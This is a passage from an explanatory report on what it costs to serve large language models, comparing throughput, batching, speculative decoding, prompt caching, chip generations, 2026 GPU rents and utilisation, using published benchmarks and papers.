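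In the model, with a similar assumption (a power of 4) and H100s at $2 an hour, Llama 3 70B runs on 7 GPUs with a batch of 136, producing 107 tokens a second per user at 27 cents per million tokens. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design as R1, runs on 54 GPUs with a batch of 247, producing 116 tokens a second per user at $1.10 per million. DeepSeek-V3 needs only about half as much arithmetic per token as Llama 70B, yet costs four times as much at nearly the same speed. The number of active parameters is therefore a poor guide to the price of fast service. Both results assume that a small helper model drafts tokens for the large one to check.

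Spreading the work over more GPUs does little to lower the cost of long texts. With 100,000 tokens of context, Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, has to read about 36 gigabytes of KV cache for every token it writes. At $2 per GPU-hour, reading the cache alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. Each user has a separate cache, so a bigger batch doesn't lower this cost per token, and adding GPUs shortens the reading time but raises the rent in proportion. Erdil expects DeepSeek-V3 to cost about a sixth as much at that length because its cache is much smaller.

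Erdil also compared the simple version with what customers paid. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models and sells access by the token, charged 20 cents per million tokens for Llama 3 8B and 90 cents for Llama 3 70B. Both prices appeared to be less than twice the GPU rent, which implies a gross margin under 50 percent before idle time and staff. This 2025 comparison uses 2024 prices and theoretical costs. The simple version ignores network bandwidth, so it probably underestimates the cost of serving and overestimates the margin. However, Erdil found that the 70B service was faster and cheaper than the full model allows without drafting, so Fireworks' real costs may have been lower than the full model's.

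Patel and colleagues made a similar estimate for DeepSeek-R1 in 2026. Crusoe, a cloud company, charged $1.35 per million input tokens and $5.40 per million output tokens, at about 36 tokens a second per user. They used benchmark results to estimate that its costs were at most $0.23 and $2.96. The output price is again a little under twice the cost, but the input price is about six times the cost. The estimate assumes that Crusoe uses all the latest techniques and has no idle GPUs, so its real margins are probably lower.

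### The curve in practice

Real hardware shows the same trade-off. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports the best measured throughput at several speeds, with 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per request. Throughput includes both input and output tokens, and the costs below assume $2 per GPU-hour.

| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per GPU | Cost per million tokens |
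|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,388 | $0.40 |
| 50 | 982 | $0.57 |
| 75 | 647 | $0.86 |
| 100 | 249 | $2.23 |

Going from 30 to 75 tokens a second roughly doubles the cost, and going from 75 to 100 multiplies it by another 2.6. People read at perhaps 5 to 10 tokens a second, so for a chatbot most of this speed is wasted once the answer has started. Speed matters much more for reasoning models, where the user waits for thousands of hidden tokens, and for coding agents that work through dozens of steps.

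### Eight GPUs or ninety-six

*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) compares a small and a large installation, both running DeepSeek-R1 on H100s. It spreads the $350,000 price of an eight-GPU server over two years and adds electricity, for a total of $21 an hour, or about $2.60 per GPU.

| | One 8-GPU server | 96-GPU cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $21 | $252 |
| Output tokens per second per GPU | 34 | 2,787 |
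| Output tokens per hour | 0.98 million | 963 million |
| Cost per million output tokens | $21 | $0.26 |

The server figure is based on 16 users who each get 17 tokens a second, about 270 in total. The cluster figure comes from SGLang's test. Each GPU costs the same per hour in both, so the eightyfold gap comes entirely from how many tokens each GPU produces.

Yuan and Long attribute the gap to the experts. Each token uses 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so each expert processes only one thirty-second of the batch, and the batch must be 32 times larger to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. They estimate that this takes about 148 users per H100 with an ordinary 4-bit model and about 4,700 with DeepSeek-R1. An eight-GPU server has enough memory for the caches of only about 2,200 users with 32,000 tokens each. Even at 620 tokens a second, its highest speed in their source, the server used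 about 0.6 percent of its arithmetic capacity, compared with about 20 percent for the cluster.

The cluster is cheaper, but a factor of eighty is too high for most practical comparisons because the server in the table was badly underused. Cognitive Computations' *DeepSeek-R1-AWQ* reports a test of the 4-bit model on the same kind of server, which handled 32 requests at a time at about 30 tokens a second each. That total of about 960 tokens a second lowers the cost to about $6 per million output tokens. SGLang's own baseline, which used tensor parallelism on pairs of servers with 16 GPUs per pair, would cost about $1.35 at Yuan and Long's prices. The cluster beat that baseline by a factor of 5.2.

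The 26 cents leaves out the cost of prefill. The SGLang team measured decode on 72 GPUs and assumed that enough prefill capacity was available, but Yuan and Long apply the result to all 96 GPUs as if they all decoded. With 2,000-token prompts and 500-token answers, nine decode servers writing 200,000 tokens a second would need about 15 more servers for prefill, at the 52,300 input tokens a second that SGLang reached on each. Those servers would raise the cost to about 70 cents per million output tokens. DeepSeek's own service averaged 14,800 output tokens a second per decode server, two-thirds of SGLang's result. At $21 an hour per server, that is 39 cents per million output tokens, again without prefill.

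Users of the cluster also wait longer. With 256 requests on each GPU, each user gets about 10 tokens a second, compared with 17 on the single server. Yuan and Long dismiss a setting in which the single server handles 100 users at 6 tokens a second each, at a cost of $9.41, because 6 tokens a second is below reading speed. The cluster's 10 isn't much better. Yuan and Long also argue for a rival product, a memory-heavy chip from the Taiwanese company Skymizer, and they thank two Skymizer managers for help with the chip's specifications and prices.

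SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* offers a more even comparison, running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on an eight-GPU server and a 72-GPU rack. Both use Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips and cost nearly the same per GPU-hour ($2.26 and $2.31). The token costs again count input and output tokens together.

| Tokens per second for each user | 8-GPU server | 72-GPU rack |
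|---|---|---|
| 71 | $0.26 (about 23 users) | $0.07 (about 1,113 users) |
| 129 | $0.51 (about 5 users) | $0.18 (about 291 users) |
| 187 | $1.16 (1 user) | $1.28 (about 13 users) |

The rack is almost four times cheaper per token at 71 tokens a second, but it has no advantage at 187, because the batches are then so small that they hardly use the fast network. These figures may understate the rack's cost, since SemiAnalysis warns that costs for setups with separate prefill machines can count only some of the chips.

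The obstacle for a small operator is having too few users. The rack costs about $166 an hour however many people use it, while the server costs about $18. A company with 20 simultaneous users would pay nine times as much for the rack and leave it nearly empty. In Yuan and Long's comparison, the cluster costs as much as twelve separate servers, which would serve 192 people at 16 users each, so an operator with about 200 simultaneous users should already prefer the cluster. With 32 users per server, as in the Cognitive Computations test, the break-even point is about 400. Getting near 26 cents takes many thousands of simultaneous users.

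Most small operators can avoid the problem by buying tokens from a company that pools many customers' requests. Crusoe's $5.40 is about a quarter of what Yuan and Long's server costs per output token, and somewhat less than the better-run server's $6, although Crusoe also charges for input. Organisations that must keep the model on their own premises can't do this, but they can pay more per token or choose a smaller model that needs fewer users to fill the GPU.

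### How providers sell speed

AI companies sell different points on this curve as separate services. *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a standard price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Anthropic's strongest general-release model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 and $50. Both companies charge twice as much for a fast mode and discount batch requests, which they may process hours later. OpenAI's batch price is half its standard price. Anthropic's batch service has been half price since it started in 2024, and the table assumes the same discount for Fable 5.2.

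| Price per million tokens (input / output) | Batch | Standard | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $4 / $20 | $8 / $40 | $16 / $80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $5 / $25 | $10 / $50 | $20 / $100 |

Batch work is cheap to serve because nobody is waiting for it. The provider can pack it into the largest batches that fit in memory and run it overnight, when GPUs would otherwise be less busy.

Anthropic says its fast mode runs the same model up to 2.5 times faster. When the company introduced it for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it cost six times the normal price, at $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026). Patel and colleagues showed that smaller batches on the same chips could explain the speed, though some users had guessed that Anthropic must be using new hardware. On Nvidia's B200, serving DeepSeek-R1 cost about 56 cents per million output tokens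 at 50 tokens a second per user and about $4 at 125 tokens a second, so 2.5 times the speed cost about seven times as much.

By late 2026 the surcharge had fallen from six times to two. Better software may have made fast service cheaper to run, since techniques that draft several tokens ahead help most when batches are small. Anthropic may also have been charging early users a premium. In the H200 measurements, the cost of the same speed-up varies widely with where the standard service sits on the curve. Going from 30 to 75 tokens a second, also a factor of 2.5, only about doubled the cost. Without knowing the speed and batch size of Anthropic's standard service, an outsider can't tell whether fast mode earns a higher or lower margin.

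The surcharge is also much smaller than we would expect if value rose with the cube of speed, as Erdil assumes. A token that arrived 2.5 times faster would then be worth almost 16 times as much to customers, and nearly everyone would choose fast mode at double the price. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and quick rounds of code changes, and the standard mode for long tasks that run unattended. The value of speed probably depends on who is waiting. Suppose a coding task writes 20,000 output tokens at 50 tokens a second, which takes nearly seven minutes. Fast mode would save up to four minutes for an extra 80 cents of output on Fable 5.2. For a programmer who costs $100 an hour, those four minutes are worth about $6.70 if the programmer has nothing else to do.

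Slow answers can also leave expensive equipment idle. Patel and colleagues describe a coding agent that runs its experiments on a GPU rack costing $3.3 million. If the agent took 2.5 times as long, a company would need 2.5 times as many racks to do the same work in the same time, which would cost about $5 million more.

Customers who switch to fast mode in the middle of a conversation pay the full input price for the whole conversation so far on their first fast request, because fast and standard service have separate caches. On Fable 5.2, switching after 200,000 tokens costs $3.20, while reading the same text from the standard cache would cost 4 cents.

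Anthropic doesn't include fast mode in its flat-rate subscriptions. Subscribers pay for it by the token from separate usage credits, even if they haven't used up their plan's allowance, so heavy use of the most expensive service doesn't reduce the margin on a fixed monthly fee.

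## How far have better software and newer chips cut the cost?

Serving an unchanged model has become much cheaper since 2024. Better software produces more tokens per pass over the weights or avoids repeating work the GPU has already done. Newer chips have more memory and bandwidth. Rising GPU rental prices offset part of the saving through most of 2026.

### Drafting several tokens at a time

Speculative decoding puts to work the arithmetic units that sit nearly idle during decode. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, explain how it works. A small, fast model, the drafter, writes the next few tokens. The large model then processes all of them in one pass, much as it would in prefill, and calculates its own probability for each one. It accepts a drafted token with probability:

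min(1, the large model's probability ÷ the drafter's probability)

The large model checks the drafted tokens from left to right. If it rejects one, it discards that token and every one after it. It then adds one token of its own, either to replace the rejected one or to follow a fully accepted draft. The output has the same probability distribution as the large model's would alone, so the answers don't get worse.

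Suppose the drafter writes four tokens and the large model accepts each with probability 0.8. The pass always yields one token. It yields a second if the first draft survives (probability 0.8), a third if the first two survive (0.64), and so on:

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = (1 − 0.8⁵) ÷ (1 − 0.8) ≈ 3.4 tokens per pass

Even an endless draft would yield only five tokens per pass at that acceptance rate, so drafts stay short.

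Running the drafter also takes time. In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that on H100s, one pass of a 1-billion-parameter drafter took about 12.5 percent as long as a pass of Llama 3 70B. For a 0.6-billion-parameter drafter with an 8-billion-parameter model, they estimated 37.5 percent. Drafting four tokens therefore adds the time of half a pass for the 70B model, which reduces the speedup from 3.4 to 2.2. For the 8B model, it adds the time of one and a half passes, which leaves a speedup of only 1.3.

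Measured gains also shrink as the GPU gets busier. Liu and colleagues tested EAGLE, which adds a few prediction layers to the large model instead of running a separate drafter. *AgentSpec* (2026) tested a newer version of EAGLE on coding agents, and *Adaptive DHiSparse* (2026) tested DeepSeek's drafter on texts of 500,000 tokens.

| Test | Gain under light load | Gain under heavy load |
|---|---|---|
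| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics (Liu and colleagues) | 1.73× with 1 request | 1.21× with 128 |
| Qwen3-8B, coding agents (*AgentSpec*) | over 2.5× with 1 request | slower than plain decoding above 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 500,000 tokens (*Adaptive DHiSparse*) | 1.54× with 128 requests | 1.20× with 512 |

In the worked example, the large model processes five tokens per user to deliver 3.4, which is about 50 percent more arithmetic per delivered token than plain decoding. The extra arithmetic adds almost no cost while the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. Once other users' tokens could fill those units, each rejected draft token takes up capacity that could have served another user.

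The kind of text also matters, because code is more predictable than conversation. *Hybrid Spark* (2026) reports speedups of 4.17 to 5.00 times on code editing, with a small 4-billion-parameter model and only four requests at a time. A simpler method, which copies likely phrases from earlier text instead of using a trained drafter, was faster than the drafter only when the output was nearly a copy of the input. With 128 requests at a time, checking all of the copied drafts was slower than plain decoding once about a third of the text had changed.

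DeepSeek's drafter, DSpark, adjusts to both conditions. It writes all its draft positions at once, which is quick but can mix two phrases. Where "of course" and "no problem" would both fit, it may write "of problem", so a small extra step corrects each position for the token just before it. DSpark also estimates each token's chance of passing the check, and when the GPUs are busy the software drops the unlikely ones. In DeepSeek's live traffic, users got tokens 57 to 85 percent faster than with the company's previous drafter, at the same total throughput. The previous drafter already used speculative decoding, so the gain over plain decoding is larger.

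Operators can turn the extra speed into lower cost. Patel and colleagues found that drafting cut the cost of running DeepSeek-R1 on one setup from 25.1 cents to 5.7 cents per million tokens, a factor of 4.4, which is more than the extra tokens per pass would normally explain. The likely reason is that an operator with a fixed speed target can add users to the batch until each user's speed falls back to the target, so each read of the weights serves more users. They also warn that drafting helps mixture-of-experts models less than it might, because each drafted token can need different experts, which makes the GPU fetch more weights.

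### Reusing text the GPU has already read

Without prompt caching, serving software discards a request's KV cache when the answer is finished. With prompt caching, it keeps the cache, reuses it when a later request starts with the same text, and runs prefill only on the new part. The online store's support bot sends the same instructions with every shopper's question, so the GPU needs to process them only once.

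A stored cache can be reused only when the new text begins exactly as the cached text does. A token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it, so changing one word at the top makes the cache unusable from that word on. Developers therefore put fixed instructions first and anything that varies, such as the date or the customer's name, at the end.

Agents gain the most from caching because they resend their whole growing history at every step. The inference provider Umans reports in *Tokenomics, behind the scenes* that its average request has about 134,000 tokens of context and 800 tokens of output, and that 96.8 percent of the context comes from the cache. The GPUs therefore process about 4,300 new tokens per request instead of 134,000. At the H100's limit of 7,100 input tokens a second for Llama 70B, that takes 0.6 seconds instead of 19.

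A small drop in the cache hit rate can greatly increase the number of input tokens a provider has to process. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a test that replays recorded coding sessions, with a median input of 140,000 tokens, of which 99.2 percent could come from the cache under ideal conditions. At a hit rate of 96.8 percent, the provider has to process four times as many uncached tokens, because they make up 3.2 percent of the input instead of 0.8 percent.

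SemiAnalysis measures the effect on cost with its public benchmark, InferenceX, called InferenceMAX until early 2026. Its *Agentic inference costs* gives two results for Qwen3.5, a 397-billion-parameter model, on Nvidia's B200 at 100 tokens a second per user. A million tokens cost 4.4 cents with random texts of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, and no caching. They cost 0.7 cents on the recorded coding sessions. Most of that sixfold difference probably comes from caching, although the sessions also contain proportionally less output.

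At these rates, a 140,000-token agent step costs about 0.1 cents and the 9,000-token request costs 0.04 cents. The agent step costs more because it uses many more tokens, even though they are cheaper on average.

Keeping a 134,000-token cache for Llama 70B takes 44 gigabytes, more than half of an H100's memory, even while the user reads the answer or the agent waits for a test to finish. Operators can move idle caches to cheaper memory or disks and fetch them back. At 50 gigabytes a second, fetching 44 gigabytes takes about 0.9 seconds, far less time than reprocessing the text.

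*Adaptive DHiSparse* tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with its caches split between GPU memory and slower memory. With 512 requests of 500,000 tokens each, keeping every cache in GPU memory limited each decode GPU to about 1,800 tokens a second, and splitting the caches raised that to 4,217. With texts of about 33,000 tokens, all the caches fit in GPU memory, and the more complicated split system was 2.6 percent slower.

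A request also has to reach a machine that can access its cache. Umans points out that when a server fails, its users' next requests go to machines that must process hundred-thousand-token histories from the start, which slows everyone's answers until those machines catch up.

### Attention that stores and reads less

Model developers can also shrink the cache itself by changing how attention works. The change has to be in place during training, so providers get the saving only with the next model release.

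One widespread method lets several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads per layer but only eight key-value heads, which cuts its cache to an eighth of the size. Qwen3.5 has 32 query heads sharing two key-value heads, and in some layers it replaces attention with a running summary that stays the same size however long the text gets. Other models, such as GLM-5.1 from the Chinese company Z.ai, use sparse attention, in which an indexing step selects the most relevant earlier tokens and the model attends only to those.

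DeepSeek's V4 design combines compression and sparse reading. At a million tokens of context, it needs 27 percent of the arithmetic per token and 10 percent of the KV cache that the previous generation needed, according to DeepSeek's own measurements, which Umans cites. Savings of this size apply to very long texts. In a short conversation, the cache is a small part of what the GPU reads in each pass, so shrinking it changes little. With Mistral Large 2, reading the cache at 100,000 tokens costs $6.06 per million output tokens, and a cache a tenth of the size would cut that to 61 cents.

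The running summaries make prompt caching harder. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) explains that each new token overwrites the summary, so the software has to save a separate copy where the shared text ends. Those copies take memory that could otherwise be used to serve more users.

### Training a smaller model to copy a larger one

Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. Many companies use it to cut costs, but the small model has different abilities, so distillation only loosely counts as making the same model cheaper to run.

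Alongside R1, DeepSeek trained several smaller open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 79.8 percent for R1, and 62.1 percent on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71.5 percent for R1.

How much the smaller model saves depends on how many users the operator has. A 32-billion-parameter model fits on one H100, and Verma's test of one, Qwen3-32B, reached 2,236 tokens a second, or 25 cents per million at $2 an hour. Running R1 costs about $6 per million output tokens on a well-run eight-GPU server and 26 cents, not counting prefill, on the 96-GPU cluster. For an operator with a few dozen users, the small model is more than twenty times cheaper. At cluster scale most of that advantage disappears, though a large operator could probably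 also run the small model more cheaply than Verma did on a single card. Umans argues that a 5-cent token from a weak model isn't cheaper than a 50-cent token from a model that finishes the job in one attempt, and a ten-point gap on hard questions could easily mean more retries.

### Chip generations on the same model

Nvidia's main inference chips in 2026 are the older H100 and H200, the Blackwell B200 and B300, and Rubin, which is just arriving. Nvidia also sells the Blackwell chips in 72-chip racks called the GB200 and GB300. AMD's MI355X and Google's TPU v7 are the main alternatives with published results.

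| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | about 22 TB/s |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |
| Google TPU v7 | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s |

MLPerf, a set of standard tests run by the industry group MLCommons, gives a fairly clean comparison of Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips. Companies submit their own results and check each other's. In the April 2025 round, Nvidia's eight-GPU B200 server ran Llama 2 70B about three times as fast as an eight-GPU H200 server. MLPerf doesn't measure cost, but 정 (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, gave September 2026 rents of $4.56 an hour for the H200 and $6.75 for the B200. At those rents, the B200 costs 48 percent more per hour but about half as much per token.

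For large mixture-of-experts models the gap is much wider. In InferenceX's tests of DeepSeek-R1, Blackwell systems produced 9.7 times as many tokens per dollar as H100s at 40 tokens a second per user, and 65 times as many at 116. Patel and colleagues gave the H100s separate prefill machines and wide expert parallelism, so the baseline wasn't weak. But 116 tokens a second is probably close to the H100s' top speed per user, where their total output collapses, so a provider with ordinary chatbot users should expect a gain closer to tenfold.

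Sometimes a newer chip cuts the cost because its larger memory lets a model fit on one server. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up nearly 1,490 gigabytes at roughly 4 bits each. Eight B200s hold 1,440 gigabytes and eight B300s hold 2,304, so the model fits on one B300 server but needs two B200 servers and the slower network between them. In InferenceX results that Umans reproduces, the single B300 server costs between 6 and 40 cents per million tokens, depending on speed. The pair of B200 servers costs between 70 cents and $2 and reaches at most about 52 tokens a second per user. Each B300 costs only 15 percent more per hour than a B200.

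### AMD and Google

AMD's MI355X costs a large cloud company $1.50 an hour to own, compared with $1.86 for each GPU in a GB200 rack and $2.31 in a GB300 rack, according to InferenceX. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · Performance per Dollar* and *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* show that which chip makes cheaper tokens depends on the speed. The table also includes Google's chip, which Ibarra, Quilici and Shan tested. All the tests used 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and costs are per million tokens, counting both input and output.

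| Model | Speed per user | Nvidia | Other maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 62 tokens/s | $0.09 (GB300 rack) | $0.13 (MI355X) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 81 tokens/s | $0.17 (GB300 rack) | $0.19 (MI355X) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 74 tokens/s | $0.08 (GB200 rack) | $0.18 (MI355X) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99 tokens/s | $0.33 (GB200 rack) | $0.26 (MI355X) |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 100 tokens/s | $0.22 (B200) | $0.18 (TPU v7) |

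AMD does much worse on long agent sessions. For DeepSeek V4 Pro at 55 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis lists 1 cent on a GB300 rack and 5 cents on the MI355X. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues blamed AMD's software, which handled 4-bit arithmetic, separate prefill machines and wide expert parallelism reasonably well individually but badly in combination.

Google's result comes with several conditions. Every chip in that test ran at 8 bits, without drafting or separate prefill machines. Nvidia's chips keep the lead when they use 4-bit arithmetic, which the TPU v7 does not support natively. A GB300 rack with separate prefill machines also has about 30 percent better performance per dollar than the TPU over the middle of the speed range. Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning for this one model, and the software was still in private testing in September 2026. Google itself pays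 an estimated $1.03 per chip-hour, less than its customers do.

### What Nvidia claims for Rubin

In February 2026, NVIDIA promised that Rubin would deliver up to ten times Blackwell's throughput per megawatt on mixture-of-experts models. In July, the cloud company CoreWeave published a tenfold result for DeepSeek-R1. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) explains that this result applies at 150 tokens a second per user, measures throughput per unit of power rather than per dollar, and compares Rubin with a Blackwell GB200 rack running 2025 software. Each Rubin GPU also costs about $3.57 an hour to own, nearly twice the $1.84 for a GB200 GPU.

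In CoreWeave's tests of a pre-production rack, Rubin cost about two-thirds as much per token as GB200 did in July 2026 results at speeds up to 100 tokens a second, and about a third as much at 200 to 250. SemiAnalysis hadn't verified the numbers. Rubin's software will probably improve, as Blackwell's did.

NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* went further in August, claiming up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of a GB300 rack and a token cost 35 times lower on recorded coding sessions. Pulse 2.0, a business news site, noted that the test used DeepSeek V4 Pro and that SemiAnalysis had yet to review it. Long sessions suit Rubin's bandwidth, so a bigger gain than on R1 is plausible. But "up to" usually refers to the best point on the curve, which tends to be at a speed where the older chip has very little throughput.

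### The same chips, a few months later

At 150 tokens a second, Rubin was nearly 8 times cheaper than the GB200 running 2025 software, but only 1.5 to 3 times cheaper than the GB200 running July 2026 software. If the two sets of tests are comparable, better software cut the GB200's cost roughly three- to fivefold in about a year, as much as switching to Rubin does.

Gains continued into the autumn. InferenceX compares each current result with one from 30 to 60 days before, at 100 tokens a second per user. Running GLM-5.3 on the B200 became 53 percent cheaper for agent sessions. On the random texts, running Qwen3.5 became 38 percent cheaper on the B200 and 81 percent cheaper on the GB200 rack. AMD's result for GLM-5.3 got 7 percent worse. Most of the improvement comes early in a chip's or model's life, while engineers are still rewriting the code for it. The H200's results for DeepSeek-R1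 with Nvidia's own serving software didn't change between October 2025 and February 2026, because they were already close to the chip's limit.

Software can also speed up responses more than new chips do. In theory, eight B200s have enough bandwidth to generate about 3,000 tokens a second for one user of GLM-5. Actual speeds are far lower because a GPU starts and synchronises thousands of small programs, each of which takes a little time. According to SemiAnalysis, memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each chip generation, but the delay on each memory access hasn't improved. TileRT, a system that compiles the whole decode phase into one continuous program, reached 340 tokens a second on a B200 server with 8,000-token inputs, compared with 181 for the best conventional result. It serves one request at a time, so only customers who pay a large premium for speed would cover its cost.

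### Memory shortages and rents in 2026

Anyone who rented GPUs in 2026 saw less of these savings because supply was short. Advanced GPUs need high-bandwidth memory and a special packaging process, and Yuan and Long describe both as sold out into 2026–27. The shortage also reached ordinary computers, and Apple stopped selling its Mac Studio desktop with more than 96 gigabytes of memory.

In June, CFi.CN (2026), a Chinese financial news site, reported that the rent for a B200 had risen from $2.63 to $5.10 an hour and that a buyer who ordered 1,000 GPUs would wait 12 to 15 months. In early September, 정 reported that an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, up 22 percent in a month, as companies that couldn't get Blackwell or Rubin chips settled for older ones. Nebius, a cloud provider, raised its on-demand prices for four Nvidia GPU models by 17 to 21 percent from October 1, according to Scott (2026).

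If the B200's hourly rent rises from $2.63 to $5.10, each GPU has to produce 1.94 times as many tokens to keep the cost per token the same. The 38 percent saving on Qwen3.5 corresponds to 1.6 times as many tokens, which is too few to offset the increase, while the 53 percent saving on GLM-5.3 corresponds to 2.1 times as many, which is just enough. InferenceX's costs don't reflect rent increases because they assume a fixed hourly cost. That was $2.60 for the B200 in the Kimi K3 test, so a company paying September's $6.75 would pay 2.6 times the published cost per token. Companies that owned their GPUs or had signed long contracts before the spring kept the whole software saving.

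Rents for Nvidia chips began to fall in November, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Parekh (2026) wrote on November 30 that SpaceX had cut the rent on its Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 and that Anthropic was returning chips. He expects American limits on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to free up more capacity for American laboratories. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers say that some AI startups are quietly trying to sublet servers they had committed to rent. A startup that signed at September's prices and sublets at December's lower ones has to cover the difference.

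## What does unused capacity cost?

Benchmarks measure GPUs that are busy for the whole test, and few products keep them that busy. A company pays for its GPUs by the hour or the year, while its customers send requests whenever they need something, mostly during the day. The benchmark cost is therefore a floor. The real cost depends on utilisation, the share of the paid-for capacity that does useful work:

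real cost per token = full-load cost per token ÷ utilisation

A model that costs $1 per million tokens at full load costs $4 at 25 percent utilisation. When the online store's $2-an-hour GPU runs at full load, each answer costs about 0.03 cents. If only 1,000 shoppers write in each day, the store still pays $48 a day in rent, so each answer costs 4.8 cents.

Larger services have the same problem because they need enough GPUs for their busiest hours. Suppose a service needs ten GPUs for eight hours a day and two for the other sixteen. If it rents all ten on a yearly contract, it uses 112 of the 240 GPU-hours it pays for each day, or 47 percent, and its tokens cost a little over twice the benchmark figure.

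### What a quiet GPU costs per token

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, June 2026) measured how cost changes with traffic. The tests used a Microsoft cloud server with two H100s, at $6.98 per GPU-hour. They covered Llama 3.1 8B and two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B and Mixtral 8x7B, each at 16 and 8 bits. Requests with 512 input and 256 output tokens arrived at random, at average rates from 1 to 200 a second. The table shows the results for Llama at 16 bits on one GPU, with utilisation calculated from the costs.

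| Requests per second | Utilisation | Cost per million output tokens | Median wait for the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | $7.60 | 0.04 s |
| 5 | 20% | $1.54 | 0.04 s |
| 10 | 40% | $0.79 | 0.05 s |
| 25 | 85% | $0.37 | 0.11 s |
| 50 | 98% | $0.32 | 0.42 s |
| 100 | 100% | $0.31 | 2.6 s |

An estimate that assumed full load would be 24 times too low at one request a second and 2.5 times too low at ten. Across all the models, it would be 17.5 to 36.3 times too low at one request a second. That rate, 86,400 requests a day, is a lot of traffic for a small company. Estimates that assume full load are common. Patil surveyed more than 15 public cost calculators and found that over 90 percent ask only for the model and the number of tokens.

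Patil defines utilisation as actual throughput divided by maximum throughput. In the tests, it took about 25 requests a second to fill a GPU running a small model like Llama 8B.

At one request a second, a faster model doesn't lower the cost. Llama and Qwen both cost $7.60 at 16 bits, because each GPU was writing about 255 tokens a second, all that customers had asked for. Running Qwen at 8 bits cut its full-load cost from 36 cents to 21 but left its cost at one request a second about the same, so the 8-bit Qwen had the largest error, 36.3 times. Better software and newer chips therefore save money for an operator that can fill the GPU or rent fewer of them, but only add spare capacity for an operator with one quiet GPU. A cheaper, slower chip helps that operator. When Patil repeated the tests on A100s, the generation before the H100, the cost gap between quiet and busy GPUs shrank to between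 7 and 11 times.

Services that promise quick answers can't run at full load either. Patil required 99 percent of requests to get their first token within 0.3 seconds and later tokens at most 0.05 seconds apart. With that limit, Llama at 16 bits could handle 25 requests a second, at 18 percent above its lowest cost. Mixtral at 16 bits could handle only 10, and its cost nearly doubled, from 87 cents to $1.67.

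Low traffic can also make renting GPUs more expensive than buying tokens. At one request a second, Mixtral at 16 bits occupied both H100s and cost $15.25 per million output tokens, slightly more than the $15 Anthropic charged for output from Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model. At five requests a second, Mixtral's cost fell to $3.16. The comparison excludes Anthropic's charge for input tokens and its discounts for cached text and batch jobs.

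Patil calls the costs upper bounds because he turned off prompt caching and speculative decoding. That is fair for the dollar figures at full load, but the gap between quiet and busy GPUs would probably be wider with those techniques on, as it was with 8-bit weights. Patil also warns that the utilisation figure in Nvidia's monitoring tool records only whether the GPU is doing anything.

### Very long answers

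A GPU can also earn too little while it is working. In November 2026, Feng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *SnowballCost*, measured what happens when answers run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Later tokens take longer than earlier ones because the KV cache keeps growing. They describe the decode time of a single request as:

decode time = c × output length + d × output length²

The constant c covers reading the weights and the fixed work in each pass, and d covers reading the growing cache. In the tests, models had to keep writing until they reached a set length. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on vLLM, an answer of 128,000 tokens took 1.24 times as long as a forecast based on short answers, and a million tokens took 1.80 times as long as a forecast based on the 131,000-token result. With SGLang, the ratios were 1.22 and 1.67. Current services allow far fewer than a million tokens.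 GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5 allow 128,000 output tokens per request, and Anthropic's batch service allows 300,000.

Providers usually charge the same price for every output token, however long the answer. Feng and colleagues work out when that loses money:

break-even output rate = cost of the server per second ÷ price per output token

An eight-GPU server that costs $21 an hour and sells DeepSeek-R1's output at Crusoe's price of $5.40 per million tokens must generate about 1,080 tokens a second to break even on output alone. The 4-bit server in the Cognitive Computations test generated about 960, so it would lose a little on output and depend on the charge for input tokens to cover the difference.

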